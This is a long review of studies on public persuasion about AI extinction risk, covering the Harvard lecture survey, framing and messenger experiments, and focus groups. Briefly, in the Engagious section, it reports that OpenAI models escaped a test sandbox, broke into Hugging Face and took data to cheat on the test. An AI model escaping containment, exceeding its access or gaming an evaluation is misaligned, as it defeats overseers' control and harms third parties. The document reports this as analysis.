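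The same events bear on Kraus's complaint that the world around Sable is asleep. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects that an AI is behind Sable's cyberattacks. AI did help prove the hypothesis in November 2026. By then hundreds of AI company employees had signed a public warning and British lawmakers were calling for a ban, so Kraus was right that people would notice. But OpenAI, as Yudkowsky and colleagues describe it, was closer to the careless company in the book. They say agents began breaking loose in May and OpenAI did not admit it until the end of July, and then only partly.

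### Sales and political use

According to its authors, the book was "an instant bestseller", and Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said its work around the book had included many conversations with policymakers. MIRI (2026) reported that Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions were out by March 2026, with Dutch, Portuguese and Japanese ones due within weeks.

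A place on the bestseller list is limited evidence of new readers, because advance orders count towards the first week's sales and an existing following can put a book on the list. MIRI had urged its supporters to order the book in advance and offered online events with the authors to those who did. Alexander expected the book to reach tens of thousands of people, which is a lot for several chapters of argument but far below the 10 million views of the *AI 2027* film. More than a year after publication, Williams still did not have it on his list of books to read, though he had been reading about AI all year.

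Alexander also considered a more cynical theory of publishing, in which a book is "a ritual object" that exists to generate publicity and plant a paragraph or so in the public's mind. Brad Sherman's use of the book fits this theory fairly well. *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), published by his office, reports that he told graduates to "look at the title" and then said that a self-aware AI would find humanity annoying and threatening and get rid of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would die because an AI was pursuing other goals, which requires neither self-awareness nor annoyance.

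Sherman also proposed a different remedy. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies calls on countries to stop building such systems, whereas he had introduced a bill to fund research on a monitoring system that would prevent AI from developing self-awareness, ambition or a survival instinct. He had warned UCLA graduates about superhuman AI in 2005, so the book gave him a memorable title for a fear he already had.

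### The survey at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the book's case to about 180 people at a public lecture at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated the lecture, so he and Soares were evaluating an event they had both taken part in. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

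People scanned a code to answer an anonymous survey before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence in that answer and their agreement with the 2023 extinction statement. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after responses of 89 people, out of 129 who answered beforehand and 113 who answered afterwards.

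The median estimate among these 89 people rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range, so the median rose 20 points by moving from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

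The results varied with how much people said they had already known about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

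One more person, who had known nothing, moved up. Among those who had known a little, nine people moved up and none moved down. If each of the nine had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine moving up would be 1 in 512. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded more to the counterarguments, such as the idea that AI systems trained on human writing might be easier to align.

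The pattern supports Thane Ruthenis's advice to concentrate on newcomers, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which could have produced part of the difference between the groups. Someone who had just heard a surprising and convincing case may have decided that they hadn't known much before, while someone who heard nothing new may have rated their knowledge more highly.

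The audience was also unusual. People who attend an evening talk with this title are likely to be interested in the danger already. Before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Of this audience, 93% agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in other surveys. About half the people in the hall are missing from the matched results, including 40 who answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the average change is too high.

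There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they should give a higher number, even anonymously. They also answered straight away, so their answers don't show whether any change lasted. In Hovland and Weiss's study, the advantage of trusted sources had disappeared after four weeks.

Even a comparison group that stayed at home would not show what persuaded people, because the audience heard Soares's argument together with his manner and his answers to a well-informed moderator, in a setting that made the subject seem respectable. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. Confidence rose most among those who had known a little, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. But a good performance could make newcomers more confident whether or not the argument was sound.

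In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) cited the survey as evidence that the talk had "made waves" and reported that a clip of it had gone viral on TikTok. Viewers who came across the clip by accident are closer to the public MIRI wants to reach, but the survey covers only people who were in the hall.

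## Experiments that vary the message

Everyone at Soares's Harvard lecture heard the same talk, so their answers can't show whether a different version would have worked better. Several researchers have tested different messages about AI on people, and their results seem to conflict. In one survey, extinction was the least compelling of six themes, while in a set of larger experiments, headlines about extinction made people take the danger more seriously. In a small pilot, 79% of readers said that reading a text for about three minutes had made them more concerned. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

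### Extinction against jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. They take the danger seriously, but think the public will mobilise only around harms it already recognises. In October 2025 they tested this in an online survey of 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

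Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four, a method called maximum difference scaling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people likely to act, for example by signing a petition. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and below zero if they do the opposite. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

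The survey produced nearly 16,000 pairs of choices, and each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps. But the scores are only relative. Every "best" comes with a "worst", so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would motivate people to act. Respondents also didn't state their beliefs before and after reading, or have to sign anything. A respondent who already fears for her job may pick the message about jobs even though she learns nothing new from it.

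The abstract also overstates the result a little by calling extinction the weakest theme "across all demographics". It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score, while the other two averaged about zero.

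Trippenbach and colleagues varied the manner of the messages as well as the theme. Some messages stated a risk, some appealed to consensus and others told a short story. The theme mattered more than any of these tactics, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better wording alone will make messages about extinction persuasive. Messages about jobs did best, but people in focus groups who cared a great deal about their jobs rarely saw the threat as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

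### Why extinction might leave people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why messages about extinction did poorly. They admit that they inferred all three from research on other subjects, and that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI.

One possible explanation is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, a person who is reminded of dying becomes defensive, holds on harder to existing beliefs and pushes the reminder away. People would then notice a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but dismiss it. The survey fits this explanation poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well even though they also bring death to mind. People will also pay attention to a death they can picture. The focus groups that discussed children kept returning to teenagers who had confided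 in chatbots and then killed themselves, and online searches for "AI suicide" jumped after such cases while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low.

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid climb from chatbots to superintelligence feels unrealistic. This may well be why some readers rejected *AI 2027*. It explains the ranking less well, because mass unemployment, the fear that ranked first, also depends on AI continuing to improve.

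The third explanation is the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember and engage with information that relates to one's own life. Most people have had a job and a family, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. It fits the ranking best, provided "one's own life" is read fairly broadly, since messages about children came second even among people without children. An obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many could remember bombed cities.

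*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea in two experiments, though neither concerned AI risk. Both used a tool that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story in which a distant event disrupts their own lives. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to medical training that left the writer waiting 14 months for a specialist. In the other, with 894 people, it was about hackers attacking satellites. The experimenters randomly assigned people to write such a story, read an expert's story on the same subject, or use the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much larger the personal story's effect was than that of each alternative, in standard deviations.

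| Outcome | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: feels close to me | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: support for policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: feels close to me | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: support for policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The personal story made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but it strongly changed opinions about policy only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this, because satellite security divides people less than science funding does. They had also replaced two questions about policy with seven that were more sensitive, so the change of subject may not fully explain the result.

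Advocates could therefore try to make the loss of control over AI personal before they conclude that the public can't care about it and change the subject. They could describe what it would do to somebody's work, town or children. Switching to jobs changes the claim as well as the style, and someone persuaded that AI threatens their job has no particular reason to want a treaty on superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, but they acknowledge that it could lead only to age limits for chatbots.

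### What arguments did to people's estimates

AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, measured change more directly. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls that Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran for the group in 2024 with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest poll. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

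In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If people had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 80 tries. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. That is roughly 100 people against 75, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the arguments had no effect.

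AI Impacts gives the average rise as "about 1.3%". This almost certainly means 1.3 percentage points, because the answers were themselves percentages. Someone who began at the average of 24% would end at about 25.3%. If it meant 1.3% of the original estimate, the rise would be only a third of a point. Even the larger figure is tiny, and it depends partly on how Grace and Young treated answers from people who had pressed a button for a range. They converted each range to a single number near its geometric mean, so "5–25%" counted as roughly 11%.

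The answer format affected people's estimates more than most of the arguments could have. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who chose from buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Two of the buttons were for chances below 5%, and Grace and Young suspect that seeing them made a low answer feel more acceptable. When advocates quote the public's estimate of doom, the figure therefore depends partly on how the form was designed.

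The text with counterarguments was fuller and fairer but alarmed readers less, which is awkward for people who want to persuade with reasons alone. Those readers may have been reasoning well, since a good objection ought to make a person less sure. But Grace and Young compared separate polls and did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments or not, and the first poll had only 40 people. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would show whether people were weighing the objections or siding with whatever came last.

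One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's estimates, yet among the three rated most compelling. A LessWrong reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* argued that people rated it highly because it is a good argument that AI will make music.

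The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. This may be only weak evidence against the Center for AI Safety's use of a list of names, because the argument told people that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to extinction. Many readers had started well above 5%, so they had good reason to lower their estimates.

### The pilot in which 79% became more concerned

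Noah Wilson got a much stronger result from a similar study. He gave 100 people one of four short texts: a summary of experts' fears, an explanation of why AI might pursue its goals too literally, an analogy about a child who inherits a company and must hire an adult to run it, or a story in which people gradually lose control. Reading took about three minutes on average. 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about as many said it had made them more supportive of regulation.

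Wilson did not measure readers' concern beforehand and had no control group, since everyone read a warning. Readers had to judge how much their own concern had changed, just after reading something plainly meant to change it. Twenty of the hundred were friends and family. When AI Impacts asked strangers for a probability estimate before and after, only one in five raised theirs. Probability and concern are different measures, but much of the gap between the results probably comes from Wilson asking people whether their concern had changed without measuring it first.

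He calls it a definitive finding that such texts can shift people's concern, citing a "medium" effect size (Cohen's *f* of 0.228). That number measures how far apart the averages for the four texts were, not how much reading any of them changed people, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest and the explanation of literal goals lowest, an ordering worth testing again with more readers.

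### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics say extinction warnings are so effective that they draw attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five with short introductions, all about catastrophe, all about present harms or all about benefits. Few experiments on AI risk have come closer to varying the content while keeping the style nearly constant, because ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

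Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The effect is modest, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory that people push away reminders of extinction.

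The experiments found no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a result that just missed significance after correction. In the third experiment, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* similarly suggests that when people choose between messages, they choose the ones about what already worries them.

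Even a commentator who fears extinction and disliked Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" accepted the finding, in a post called *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. But the finding is limited, because people filling in a survey can rate every danger as high as they like, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Extinction could still crowd out other subjects in news coverage and parliamentary debate without changing what any reader believes.

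### Changing the words and changing the content

Some critics blame hype about AI on language that makes it sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this by giving people seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. About half the readers in each group got a version with humanlike language, and the rest got one without it. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Readers answered questions before and after, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it. Across 718 readers, the wording made little or no difference to nearly all of the answers.

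Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The data on society favoured a change by about 147,000 to 1, and the data on safety testing by 37 to 1. The result on loss of control, the subject closest to existential risk, was inconclusive.

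Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, but their experiment supports this only in part. They compared the Doomsday readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, not with those of people who had read neutral articles. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, so the second set may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of the articles. And the Doomsday articles were alarming in style as well as content, with phrases like "with the clock ticking". A calm version of the same warnings would have shown whether the style or the content changed readers' answers. The result on wording is much firmer, but it covers only one narrow feature of style and a single sitting.

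### Rating a message and being changed by it

Advocates constantly test messages by showing them to people and asking what they think, which is the cheapest method. Researchers disagree about whether this identifies the most persuasive message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that perceived effectiveness "is rarely correlated" with actual effectiveness. By contrast, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which pooled 40 results, reports a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude afterwards.

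*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that a correlation across people between ratings and attitudes can't show that messages would rank in the same order on both measures. Suppose that a message about jobs moves everyone's attitude by one point and a message about extinction moves it by two, but that everyone rates the jobs message higher. Among the readers of either message, those who rate it higher will also tend to agree with it more, so ratings and attitudes will be correlated. But an advocate who picks the higher-rated message will pick the one that changes attitudes less.

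*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a similar result from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People first rated many short appeals, and several scored higher than a standard public health message. But when different people were then shown different appeals, none of the four tested strengthened the intention to follow the guidelines consistently more than the standard message did.

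The studies of AI mostly don't conflict, because Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages people prefer, while Hoes and Gilardi tested how reading about extinction affected people. A message can be the least preferred and still change the minds of people who read it. A message about extinction may even have more room to change minds than one about jobs, because most people already believe that AI threatens jobs.

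A message can change someone's beliefs without prompting them to act, and none of these results shows that anyone acted. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of two messages was strikingly similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Researchers who can measure only attitudes can therefore still help an advocate choose between two messages, but they can't tell whether the better one will get anybody to call their representative.

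The changes may also fade. Chen and colleagues used either a video or a chatbot to try to persuade Americans that illegal immigrants should be eligible for cheaper tuition at state colleges. After five weeks, a little over half of the original effect remained for both. The studies of messages about AI described here measured people's answers within a single session.

### How well professionals predict what persuades

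If ratings are unreliable, the judgement of people who write messages for a living may not be a good substitute. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, in an experiment with more than 23,000 people. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and about 21,000 members of the public to predict the results, and both groups did barely better than chance. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners worked directly on messaging, and those with more experience or knowledge of the issue were no more accurate.

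One reason is that there may be little to predict. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed research on many writing choices and found a typical effect of about 0.10, expressed as a correlation. That is like persuading 55% of an audience instead of 45%. A reliable gain of that size would be valuable, but the effects varied so much that the option that was better on average could easily do worse in the next campaign. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, examined 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on over 500,000 people. Common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive had only limited power to predict which ones worked, and that power depended on the context.

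Expertise sometimes helps people predict how well a message will work. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks better than laypeople did, although all three groups overestimated them. Broockman and colleagues also compared short texts, and a larger contrast, such as between a speaker in a suit and one in goggles, could be easier to judge.

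Still, this should worry people who give confident advice about how to talk about AI. MIRI is sure that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and Ruthenis is sure that the first attempt to persuade someone counts most. Soares is sure that a confident speaker makes the danger easier to believe, and *Please Be Serious* confidently claims that Yudkowsky's appearances do harm. Any of them may be right, but professionals with far more practice do barely better than chance on a similar task, so an advocate's certainty and a long career in communications are both weak evidence that the advice is correct.

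Testing would cost very little. Researchers would need about 400 readers for each of two versions to reliably detect a difference of the typical size O'Keefe and Hoeken found. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 readers, so at his prices the experiment would cost about $1,250. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many readers and cost about $5,000, roughly 3% of what 80,000 Hours spent on its film of *AI 2027*.

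## Experiments that vary the messenger, and warnings from company leaders

In the summer of 2026 Engagious, an American firm that tests messages on small audiences, tried two versions of the case for regulating AI. In the first, listeners heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second left out the three men and described a real incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked another company. Engagious found that this version was more persuasive.

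### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of groups, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. The firm recruited conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a hand-held dial between 0 and 100 to show how much they agree with or like what they are hearing. Engagious' *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group* explains that the firm reads every dial each second. The moderator writes down the group's average at the end of each sentence and later asks people about the sentences that raised or lowered it. The scores are anonymous, so one or two forceful people can't sway them as easily as they can a discussion.

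Both scripts started with harms that people already worried about, such as lost jobs and damage to children, then turned to catastrophe and finally to regulation. The biggest change was in the reason for taking catastrophe seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the environment OpenAI had built to contain them and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. The immediate damage was limited, but observers interviewed for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) said this was the first real case of an AI system escaping its developer's control, a danger researchers had long worried about.

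Most participants had not heard of the attack before their session, and many were horrified. Engagious says what people had seen as conjecture in July "became reality" in August. The firm had not planned this comparison. OpenAI had admitted responsibility a week before the first round, but the full extent of the incident came out while Engagious was rewriting its script.

The rewrite changed other things too. The August script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and specific episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made listeners more receptive to the rest of the script.

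Readers also can't tell how much better the second script did. Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no dial scores or number of participants, and it doesn't report the improvement separately for liberals and conservatives. Dial scores can be hard to interpret anyway. A group average of 50 could mean that everyone was lukewarm, or that half the room agreed completely and half not at all. If the dial measures liking, a low score during an account of a cyberattack could come from someone who doesn't believe it or someone who does and is appalled.

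In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to particular rules. An advocate who wants only these measures may not need to convince anyone that AI could kill everybody, so the choice between the scripts matters less. The finding is less useful to MIRI or ControlAI, because none of the six policies would halt the development of superintelligence.

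### Names and events as reasons

Between July and August, Engagious changed both the messenger and the content of its script, replacing testimony with an account of an event. In Yudkowsky's terms, a warning from Altman matters because it suggests that evidence exists, and the August script supplied some evidence. The result therefore gives some support to advocates who want to rely on substance, though it comes from only a few focus groups.

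The sources for the event were also more credible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, before it knew whose models were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the models were its own. Listeners could believe both companies without trusting Altman's opinion about the future. Companies have little reason to invent an embarrassing security failure, but they might benefit from predicting that their product will become immensely powerful.

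But the incident, though real, is dramatic enough to persuade people of more than it proves, as the plot of *AI 2027* can. It shows that models will break rules to get a better score and that a leading company failed to contain them, but not that a more capable model would want to harm people or could defeat them. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that such test environments are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Booth also found experts who thought OpenAI had released too few details for anyone to judge how serious the incident was.

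The July script also named Musk, Altman and Amodei together, so Engagious's test can't show whether conservatives objected to one of them or to all technology executives. Conservatives may have been more open to Musk than to the other two, because he campaigned for Donald Trump and worked in his administration, but he arouses strong feelings in both directions. Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 American adults answer questions aloud in March and April for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). Their opinions of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, depended less on the product than on how they already felt about him.

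A third script containing both the names and the incident would have helped to show whether the names put people off or were merely a weak reason. If it had done worse than the August version, rather than just as well, the names were putting people off, and advocates would have a stronger case for never mentioning them.

### What the Observatory found about trusted outlets

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran two rounds of surveys when AI risk was much newer to most people. In December 2022 it recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific and showed each of ten groups a different news article or video about the risk. Before and after, it asked everyone to name three events that might cause human extinction within a century and to estimate the chance that AI would do so. On average, 40% of people either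 mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher afterwards, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

That is a rise of 6.8 percentage points, about five times what AI Impacts later got from short written arguments. An article or a video contains much more material than a short argument, and the Observatory's participants started from a lower estimate. But the Observatory's first measure is very easy to move, since people who have just watched a video about AI destroying humanity will naturally think of AI when asked for causes of extinction. The study had no comparison group. The Observatory guessed from earlier research that about half of the effect would last, but it did not follow up with participants.

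A CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking seemed to do especially well. One reader thought this was because Hawking was known as a genius and, unlike Musk, struck few people as politically divisive. Another doubted that reputation explained it and pointed to the smooth delivery of James Barrat, a writer on AI who also appeared. Because both men were in the same clip, its success can't show which of them mattered.

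In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven more items to 350 Americans, each to a group of 50. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% for the Fox News article and 62% for the Fox News video. Yudkowsky wrote one of the two *Time* articles, and Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, wrote the other with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

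| Item | Named AI or ranked it higher | Rise in average estimate of extinction | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time* (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time* (Barten and Yampolskiy) | not stated | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
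| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The first and last columns support the Observatory's suggestion that trusted outlets move people more. Together, the four items from trusted outlets with a figure in the first column affected 49% of 200 people, and the two Fox items affected about 30% of 100, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The middle column supports the suggestion much less. The Fox video raised estimates as much as *The Economist* did, and *Time* published both the item with the largest rise and one of the two with the smallest, a difference that trust in *Time* can't explain.

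The items also differed in content and length. Longer articles tended to have more effect, and after the first round a reader asked whether length could be separated from the style of the source. To isolate trust, the Observatory would have had to attribute the same article to two different sources, as Hovland and Weiss did with *Pravda* and Robert Oppenheimer. Its participants also came from Prolific, whose users lean liberal and educated. A more conservative sample might have trusted Fox more and CNN less.

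Yudkowsky's *Time* article raised the average estimate of extinction risk more than any other item did, which counts against the view that he repels the public. But readers did not see or hear him, so the result is compatible with the advice in *Please Be Serious* that he should stick to writing.

These findings describe an audience that has largely disappeared. Before seeing any material, only 6.9% of participants in the first round and 12.3% in the second named AI as a possible cause of extinction. The Observatory reports this as 178% growth, but the increase is 78%. By September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The figures aren't comparable, because people say yes to a direct question more readily than they think of an answer themselves, but few Americans can still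 be hearing the idea for the first time.

### Two randomised experiments in which the source hardly mattered

Unlike the Observatory, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the source separately from the content in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental harms, or nothing. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist. People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and those who had read nothing averaged 8.5.

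The positive text raised ratings by 20 points when it came from a scientist and by 21 when it came from a journalist. The negative text lowered them by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the journalist. The source significantly affected only one of more than a dozen outcomes, which included support for regulation and plans to use AI. People were keener on an AI-enabled fridge when the positive text came from the scientist. With so many outcomes, one such difference will often arise by chance.

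Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested a more surprising messenger, an AI model, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans a short message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, supporting one of four policies: research on engineering the climate, importing drugs, paying college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for what users post. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

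Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. It rose about one point more with the human label than with the AI label, with an uncertainty range from about 0.8 points in favour of the AI label to 2.9 in favour of the human label. Nearly all readers believed the label, and among those who did, the human label's advantage was 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Among older readers, support rose about three points less for messages they thought an AI had written than for messages with the human label.

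The sources in these experiments were much closer in credibility than Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, which may be why the results seem to contradict the classic finding that a trusted source persuades better. Brodeur and colleagues compared a scientist describing findings with a journalist describing a scientist's findings, so both messages drew on a scientist's expertise. Gallegos and colleagues called both of their authors experts. They also had GPT-4o cite evidence and expert endorsements, which gave all participants some authority to rely on besides the label.

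The results should carry over fairly well to advocates' choice of byline for a newspaper article. If the article clearly explains the reasons for fearing AI, it probably matters little whether the byline is a researcher's or a science reporter's. Yudkowsky's account of authority implies roughly the same thing, because readers of these texts had the reasons in front of them.

These findings carry over less well to a bare warning of extinction. A reader can follow an explanation of how much electricity a data centre uses, but few can judge whether training will give a future AI system dangerous goals, so readers have a greater need for a source they trust. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which people had weak opinions, to give the messages a good chance of working. People may have had weak opinions about AI risk in 2022, but they no longer do. Neither experiment used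 a well-known person whom participants might already love or hate, or a source who would profit from being believed.

*messages frames and messengers*, a post by someone who works in climate communications, proposes training doctors, clergy and other trusted professionals to talk about AI with people who aren't looking for information about it. The writer found nobody doing this for AI safety. The two experiments give no reason to expect a doctor's warning to be especially persuasive, but people who would never open an article about AI may listen to a doctor.

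### Why company leaders are a hard case

The head of an AI company knows things that outsiders don't, including what its unreleased models can do. He also has a lot of money at stake, but it is hard to say whether that gives him more reason to exaggerate the risks of AI or to play them down.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) assumes that people in the industry will play down the danger. It compares them with the tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and argues that nobody can count on an industry to support limits on itself. On that view, a chief executive who says his product could kill everyone is speaking against his own interest, which is usually a good reason to believe someone. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts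 but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

The opposite view is that when company leaders warn about AI, the warning is closer to a boast about their product. A cancer risk doesn't make cigarettes more appealing to buyers, but a machine powerful enough to threaten civilisation may well appeal to investors.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that a chief executive would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, the listener should raise the estimate to

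(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If the executive would give the warning 90% of the time in either case because it attracts investors, the estimate should stay at 20%. Someone who considers the warnings pure marketing therefore has reason to ignore them, but the marketing motive is not evidence that AI is safe.

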